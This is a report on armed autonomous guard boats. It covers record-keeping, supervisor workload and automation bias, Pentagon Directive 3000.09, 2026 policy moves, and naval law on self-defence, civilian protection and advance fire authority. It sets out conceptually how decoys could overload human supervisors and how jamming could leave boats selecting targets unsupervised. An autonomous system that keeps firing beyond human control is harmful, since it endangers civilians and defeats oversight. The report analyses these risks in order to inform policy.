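Investigators could reconstruct the Vincennes disaster because the ship's computers had recorded it. A guard boat that acts without radio contact needs records at least as good, because no one is aboard to witness what happens. The useful records are the camera and radar data, every order the boat received and when, the permission in force at each moment, the software version, and the reason the software logged for each change of task.

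The supervisor's console also has to keep a log. If the boat's log contains no order to cease fire, the supervisor may never have sent one, or jamming may have blocked it. Investigators can tell which happened only by comparing the two logs, and only if the clocks are synchronized. After a USV capsized its support boat in Channel Islands Harbor in 2025, the Navy would not say whether a person or a fault had started the engine. Investigators with good logs should be able to determine that within hours.

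A boat may sink with its records or be captured. Boats could send one another brief summaries of important events, such as a shot, and encrypt the full recordings. Each entry can include a code calculated from the previous one, so that changing an old entry creates a detectable mismatch. These measures don't prevent a wrong shot, but they let a navy find out whether the limits failed or a person set them badly.

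### How many boats one person can supervise

A working link is useful only if the person at the other end has time to answer. Researchers who study the control of several robots estimate the number one person can handle, which they call the fan-out, as

F = N ÷ I + 1

where N is the time a boat can be left alone and I is the time each intervention takes. The extra one is the boat receiving attention while the others look after themselves. If a boat can run for 18 minutes between interventions of 2 minutes each, then F = 18 ÷ 2 + 1 = 10.

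At ten boats, the supervisor is busy for all 60 minutes of every hour. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain tested how close to that limit people can work. They had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated in-flight missiles to new targets. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. The results suggested that performance declines once a person is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

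In the example, that threshold reduces the number of boats from ten to seven. It also casts doubt on the 2014 claim that one operator could control 20 or 30. If each intervention takes 2 minutes, a supervisor of 30 boats would stay within the 70 per cent limit only if each boat needed help no more than once every 86 minutes. Boats might need help that rarely on an empty sea, but not among fishing boats.

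The formula also leaves out the delay before the supervisor notices that a boat needs help. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell added the time that vehicles spend waiting. This cut their estimates of how many aircraft one person could control by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators had lost track of what was happening. A poor radio link would also reduce the number of boats one person could supervise. If slow pictures and repeated messages lengthen each intervention from 2 minutes to 4, the fan-out in the example drops from ten boats to five.

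An attacker can make all the alarms happen together, which is a more dangerous problem that averages don't show. If three craft set off alarms at the same moment, 90 seconds before they reach the ship, a supervisor who needs 60 seconds to judge each one can finish judging only one in time.

| Alarm | Supervisor starts | Supervisor decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 s | 60 s | 30 s to spare |
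| B | 60 s | 120 s | 30 s too late |
| C | 120 s | 180 s | 90 s too late |

The supervisor makes only the first decision in time. Yet the fan-out formula would give this supervisor a limit of 11 boats if each needed a 60-second intervention about once every ten minutes. A second supervisor could decide alarm B in time but not C, so deciding all three in time takes three people. Alternatively, the guard boats could raise the alarm earlier. A 40-knot attacker covers 2 nautical miles in 180 seconds, so if the alarms came when the craft were 2 nautical miles away, one person could just decide all three, but there would be no time left to act on the last decision.

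If the supervisor is too overloaded to decide about craft B and C, the guard boats get no answer to their requests, just as if the link had failed. They should probably respond as they would under jamming, by warning and blocking without firing, which may also slow the other craft enough for the supervisor to catch up. Otherwise, an enemy could use two cheap decoys to defeat a rule requiring human approval, or to provoke boats with advance authority into shooting at whatever was around the decoys.

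### When the supervisor trusts the screen

The quickest way to get through three alarms is to accept whatever the software suggests. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied this habit in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without the aid. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. The participants were students rather than trained sailors, but the experienced crew of the Vincennes was also misled by a false report.

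Misplaced trust and poor communications combined in a case from the Iraq war. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the battery's system had classified the aircraft as a missile heading for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which might have made them doubt the classification. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

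A guard boat's supervisor could be in much the same position, seeing a label that looks certain while a weak radio link limits the information that might correct it. Navies could train for this by putting false labels into exercises and recording how often supervisors accept them. The console could also show the camera picture for a few seconds before the software's label, so that the supervisor forms an opinion first. That would add perhaps five seconds to each decision, during which a 40-knot boat travels about 100 metres.

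## Who may authorise fire under Pentagon policy and the law of naval warfare

A commander who wants a guard boat to keep firing after its radio link fails needs permission as well as suitable software. For American forces, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, controls which weapons a unit may use and how much their software may decide. The law of naval warfare and the commander's rules of engagement determine whether anyone may fire at a particular boat.

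### How the directive sorts weapons

The latest public version of the policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further operator input. This includes weapons that an operator can override, which the directive calls operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

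Pentagon policy treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person selects the target, even if nobody approves each shot. Its software may find, track and rank craft and choose when to fire. BAE's machine gun was probably semi-autonomous, because the coxswain picked the target and the software only aimed and timed the shots. HavocAI's boat in the mock chase would have been an autonomous weapon if it had carried a warhead and nobody had picked out the "threat vessel".

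A target group must be a specific set of targets, such as one flotilla of enemy vessels, not a type of target. A supervisor who marks six boats on a screen has therefore selected a target group, but a supervisor who orders the guard boats to fire on anything faster than 30 knots has left the selection to software.

Commanders and operators of both kinds of weapon must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version did not contain the phrase "human in the loop" either. The judgment can come well before the shot, because officials reviewing a weapon look for it in mission planning as well as execution. For example, a captain exercises it when deciding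 where and for how long the guard boats may fire.

A weapon must also finish its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator. Its controls must show trained operators what the weapon is doing and how to switch its functions off.

### Who approves an autonomous weapon

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These weapons need a second approval before any unit can use them, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering.

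At the second stage they check that operators can exercise the required judgment, that tests covered realistic enemy countermeasures, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that somebody will monitor it for changes in its surroundings or data. A substantial change to the software, mission, surroundings or intended targets requires a new review. A guard boat approved to fire at uncrewed attackers on the open sea would probably need one before working among ferries in a harbour.

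The directive forbids commanders in the field to use or modify a weapon in a way that needs senior approval unless they have that approval. A ship's captain therefore has no authority to let a boat's gun start selecting its own targets. The Navy's Delegated Autonomy Levels are service guidance, so they should not be able to override a Pentagon directive.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. The U.S. Congress later included a provision on notification of waivers in Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*.

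### Do the exemptions cover a guard boat?

Some autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. The most relevant exemption is for operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and other platforms with people aboard. These weapons may select and engage "materiel targets" in local defence to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks.

This exemption probably covers a weapon on a separate boat. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive allowed only "onboard defense" of crewed platforms, which fitted a Phalanx bolted to the ship it protects. The 2023 version allows "onboard and/or networked defense". It explains that a networked weapon defending a base on land can be located elsewhere, but does not repeat this explanation for ships. Even so, the word "networked" would add little if the weapon still had to be aboard. The directive does not specify how far "local" extends.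 A guard boat 2 miles from a transport is arguably defending it locally, but this is much harder to argue if the boat goes 20 miles to meet a suspicious craft.

The policy is less clear on whether the exemption covers a crewed attack boat. The 2012 version barred these weapons from "selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version says "materiel" instead and leaves the definition to the Pentagon's military dictionary. Older editions of that dictionary listed ships and aircraft as materiel. On a broad reading, a speedboat is materiel whoever is aboard, because the software selects the boat and not the crew. The history of automatic defences such as Aegis supports this reading, since navies built them partly to stop crewed aircraft. Against it, the limit would have little purpose if it stopped applying whenever a person was in a vehicle. A bullet that hits an open skiff is also much more likely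 to hit someone than to sink the boat.

A disguised attacker is even harder to classify. A fishing boat packed with explosives is a weapon, but the software would need evidence of the explosives before it could treat the boat as military equipment.

The directive set up a working group that can advise whether a particular weapon needs senior review. A navy planning to let guard boats fire at crewed craft would be wise to consult the group, or to go through the review anyway.

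Another limit on the exemption matters more under jamming. An operator-supervised weapon must be designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the system fails. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A boat designed to keep choosing targets after jamming has cut off its supervisor does not seem to meet that definition, and would then need approval from the senior officials.

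If the supervisor marked a particular craft before the link failed, however, a boat that engages only that craft is semi-autonomous. The 2012 version had a separate sentence forbidding semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets after losing contact. The 2023 version omits that sentence, but its definition of semi-autonomous has much the same effect, because a boat that picks a new target by itself no longer meets it.

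| What the guard boat does | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Watches and follows, with no weapon aboard | Outside the directive | No |
| Fires at a craft that the supervisor selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Selects among uncrewed boats in a mass attack on a crewed ship, under supervision | Operator-supervised autonomous | Probably not |
| Does the same against boats with people aboard | Operator-supervised autonomous | Unclear |
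| Keeps selecting targets after jamming cuts off the supervisor | Autonomous | Probably yes |

A further exemption, added in 2023, covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. It does not require a time-critical or saturation attack, so on paper the Pentagon can more easily field a weapon that defends an uncrewed boat than one that defends a crewed ship. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop armed robots. He read the exemption as covering attacks on equipment but not on personnel, which leaves unclear whether it covers attacks on equipment with people inside.

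The exemptions remove one layer of approval, but none of them gives permission to fire. The requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment still apply.

### A new doctrine and an overdue directive

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets, without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter says that a human in the loop initiates actions in current systems, and that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

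Both statements can be true because the doctrine describes the future and the official described the present. But the official did not say which decisions are critical. A Phalanx in automatic mode selects and fires at targets by itself, so the official's statement is accurate only if the Pentagon doesn't count that as AI. The doctrine suggests the direction the Pentagon expects to take with guard boats, but it does not approve any weapon. It warns against relying too much on AI and keeps commanders responsible for following the law.

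President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the defence secretary to update the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. The 2023 text therefore remains the best guide to the rules, although the Pentagon could have changed them without publishing the change.

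The memorandum orders officials to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. A guard boat that fires while out of contact would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a quick rewrite would weaken the safeguards. In his letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy would have a reason to trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, because that country might then close its bases to American forces. Guard boats would be vulnerable to such a trick because they would protect ships in foreign harbours, where an enemy could send decoys among the local fishing boats.

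Others want the update to settle what the directive covers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover both the vehicle that strikes and software that selects targets and commands other vehicles. That would suit a swarm, in which a program aboard the protected ship might decide to attack and the guard boat would only carry out the decision. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

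Congress may also write some of the rules into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a Senate committee's draft that would make the review process a legal requirement. Autonomous weapons would have to allow supervision, give operators a way to intervene and keep records of how they selected targets. A central register would record failures and near misses, and for guard boats those records would be more useful than successful demonstrations. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang was unsure whether the Senate's text would become law.

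### Whether the Pentagon can enforce its own rules

A review depends on the people and tests behind it. In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials responsible for ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Officials for three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials for four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Some projects were at an early stage, and no published account identifies any of the ten as a guard boat.

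The division that helps projects follow those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Liang adds that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its independent operational testing office by two-thirds. That office sets the standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, and the Senate draft would give it more to do.

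To speed up approvals of weapons that shoot down drones, Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September that sets a ten-day target for their legal reviews, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo covers defence against uncrewed aircraft, so it would not apply to a gun meant for use against boats. It might apply to a guard boat's anti-drone weapon, but a navy that later wanted to use that weapon against boats would probably need another review.

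### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should start work by 1 October 2027, with a commander nominated by 7 January. Its mission includes working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The team planning the command must also tell the services to create robotics career fields.

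Making AUTOWARCOM a full command requires legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in Congress as doubtful. According to the planning memo, Hegseth could delegate the authority he already has if the legislation does not pass.

The command could help the Navy with the training and organisation Admiral Caudle worried about in January. But its published mission does not give it the power to approve autonomous fire, which under the directive still belongs to the three senior officials. It might not direct guard boats in action either. The Senate committee's draft proposes a similar command that would develop doctrine and train forces but operate through the existing regional commands, so a captain in the Gulf would probably still take orders from CENTCOM.

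### Can a boat without a crew be a warship?

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and carries its markings. A commissioned officer must command it, and its crew must be under military discipline. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts most of its navigation rules as customary law, which binds states because they consistently follow it.

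A GARC can meet most of this definition because it belongs to the Navy and its squadron has a commissioned commander and trained sailors. But the convention also uses the word "manned", which on a strict reading means that somebody has to be aboard. Lawyers who prefer a flexible reading point out that the requirement comes from efforts in 1907 to distinguish converted merchant ships from privateers, which were private ships licensed to attack an enemy's shipping. Its purpose was to keep armed ships under state control, and sailors at a console ashore can serve that purpose. The flexible reading is persuasive for a boat under close supervision, but less so for one that chooses its targets after losing contact with its entire crew.

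Others treat a small USV as equipment belonging to the ship or unit that controls it, like a torpedo or a helicopter. This view avoids the question of the crew, but fits a guard boat launched from a destroyer better than a large vessel that sails alone for months.

Whether a guard boat counts as a warship makes little difference to whether another country may seize it in peacetime. State-owned ships used only for non-commercial government service also have immunity on the high seas, and the US Navy regards its USVs as immune even when it does not class them as warships. The boat's status matters more in war, because by tradition only warships may exercise belligerent rights at sea, such as stopping and capturing merchant vessels. If a guard boat is not a warship, it is safest for a crewed warship to give the order and use the boat as its instrument.

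Immunity does not protect a military boat from its enemy in a war. Iranian forces could lawfully try to capture the American Saildrone near Larak in September 2026, and American forces could lawfully attack them as members of an enemy force. If the people in the boats were fishermen, they were civilians, and American forces could lawfully attack them only if they were taking a direct part in the fighting. Towing away a drone to help the Revolutionary Guard might count as taking part, but clearing it from fishing nets would not. Whether firing those missiles was lawful therefore depends on what the person who approved it knew about the people in the boats, which neither government has disclosed.

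### Self-defence and hostile intent

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". A ship's crew may use force that is necessary to stop an attack and proportionate to the threat. In a war, commanders may also attack enemy forces that are not threatening anyone at that moment. Guard boats would need different instructions for peacetime and war, because in peacetime identifying a boat as Iranian is not enough to justify firing on it.

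In 2003 the International Court of Justice did not rule out that the mining of a single military vessel could justify self-defence. The case concerned American strikes against Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s. The court rejected the American claim of self-defence, partly because the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible for the attacks it cited.

Governments and lawyers disagree more about how early a ship may fire. The American rules of engagement allow force against hostile intent, which they define as the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" does not have to mean immediate. Critics accept firing just before an attack lands but fear that a looser test would allow killing on suspicion. The investigators of the Rappahannock shooting concluded that a boat of fishermen had shown hostile intent, which gives this objection some weight.

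A guard boat has no crew, which changes when force is necessary. Danger to the boat itself is a weak reason for firing at people. The stronger reason is danger to the crewed ship it protects, which depends on how far away the attacker is and what defences remain. A shot that is lawful half a mile from a transport could be unnecessary 3 miles away, when another guard boat still has time to block the attacker.

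Authority to fire also depends on the nationality of the ship being protected. American commanders have standing authority to defend their own unit and other American forces nearby, but they need further authority to defend foreign ships. In a convoy with an American transport and a foreign tanker, different orders could apply to the same attack boat depending on which ship it was heading for, so a supervisor would need both sets of orders before the convoy sailed.

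### Doubt, warning and the duty to stop

In an armed conflict, a commander must distinguish military targets from civilians and take precautions to spare them. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea. It also requires commanders to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. The United States has not ratified the protocol, and for years the Pentagon's law of war manual rejected the presumption of civilian status. Under a 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

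No treaty sets a percentage for how sure a commander must be before firing, but a software alert alone is plainly not enough. In the earlier example, a boat flagged by the software had only a 4.5 per cent chance of being the attacker, so a commander would need further evidence. If the boat kept coming after a warning, the chance rose to about even, assuming one harmless crew in 20 missed the warning. A commander could then reasonably hesitate if there was still time to block the boat.

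The commander of an uncrewed boat can also reasonably be expected to send it close to a suspicious skiff for a better look before firing. Because the boat has cameras and loudspeakers, investigators may judge a mistaken shot by a higher standard.

The law also protects people who surrender or are shipwrecked. The Second Geneva Convention requires each side to take all possible measures after a fight at sea to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. A guard boat's software would have to recognise that people clinging to a burning hull are no longer targets. The Corsair's rescue of two American soldiers off Oman suggests that a USV could also help pick up survivors.

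### Is fire authority given in advance lawful?

No existing treaty specifically forbids a commander to authorise fire before the radio link fails. Views differ on when the commander must make the legal judgments. One view is that the attack begins when the commander launches the boat with its instructions. On this view, the commander can meet the law's requirements at launch, as with a missile fired at a distant ship, if the boat's operating area and time are limited enough for the commander to foresee what it will encounter.

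The opposing view is that each use of force against a particular craft is a separate attack, which somebody has to judge with current information. The First Additional Protocol supports this view to some extent, because it requires those in charge to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Defenders of advance authority can reply that people who have lost contact cannot learn anything new, and that the duty covers only what is feasible. That reply is weaker if the commander expected the jamming, because he then chose to use a weapon he knew he could not stop.

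Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restricting the rest. The rest could attack only objects that are military by nature, within limits on area and duration, and only where civilians are absent. Human supervisors would have to be able to intervene in time.

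An order to engage one marked craft within a mile of the ship for ten minutes raises few objections on any of these views, as long as the guard boat keeps the craft in sight. An order to fire on any suspicious craft for an afternoon would be very hard to defend. It fails the Red Cross's test in two ways, because nobody could intervene and because a fishing boat used as a bomb is a military target only because of how it is being used. The commander also could not know in advance how many suspicious craft the guard boat would meet, or how many of them would only be fishing.

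### Blocking a boat under the collision rules

A guard boat has to manoeuvre legally long before it fires. The international collision regulations of 1972 apply to every kind of vessel and require a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". Some lawyers doubt that a computer can keep such a lookout. Others consider cameras and microphones sufficient if the boat, or a person watching remotely, can respond in time. The second view is more practical, but it means that a boat relying on its supervisor to keep lookout needs a reliable link to navigate safely.

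Blocking a boat is harder to justify than following it. A motorboat must normally keep clear of a vessel engaged in fishing, but a guard boat trying to block one might deliberately cross its bow. The collision regulations allow departures to avoid immediate danger, and self-defence may justify obstructing a boat that threatens the ship, but neither gives a navy a general right to obstruct ordinary traffic.

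In American waters, federal rules require vessels to slow down within 500 yards of a large US naval vessel and to stay at least 100 yards away unless they have permission. On the high seas, a navy can warn mariners to keep their distance but cannot claim the water as its own. A published warning makes a boat that comes closer somewhat more suspicious, but it does not make the boat a lawful target, since its skipper may never have seen the notice.

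### Reviewing the weapon and holding someone responsible

States that have joined the First Additional Protocol must check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they use it. The United States conducts similar reviews as a matter of policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires one before development and another before fielding. The legal conclusion rarely changes for a machine gun, but a software update could change which craft a guard boat fires at, even if its gun stays the same. Lawyers would therefore need the results of new tests as well as a description of the weapon.

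If a guard boat killed fishermen, investigators would first look at the person who approved the shot. They could also examine whoever set the boat's limits, allowed it to operate among civilian traffic or ignored reports of failures. A commander can be criminally responsible for crimes by subordinates he should have controlled. That rule is hard to apply to software, because a program cannot commit a crime. A commander who neither intended the deaths nor acted recklessly may not have committed a crime either.

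Critics of autonomous weapons call this a responsibility gap. Their opponents point out that people who make tragic mistakes often aren't convicted either, as the Vincennes case shows. They add that a navy can still discipline the commander and the state can still pay compensation. The critics' objection is strongest when several people each made a small decision and nobody chose the target. Having a named officer approve each target, or each marked group, removes most of the uncertainty about who is responsible.

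### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he has called "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", as NDTV notes. The experts' group had the narrower task of drafting elements of a possible agreement before a review conference in November 2026.

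The group's working texts have included limits on an attack's target types, area and duration, and human judgement and control suited to the circumstances. A guard boat whose supervisor approves each target could operate within such limits. The proposals would matter more for a boat that selects crewed craft by itself, especially if jamming prevented anyone from stopping it.

Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single government can block a protocol. A new protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have consented to it, and it binds only the states that accept it. A protocol agreed in November therefore could not have changed the rules for guard boats by the end of 2026.
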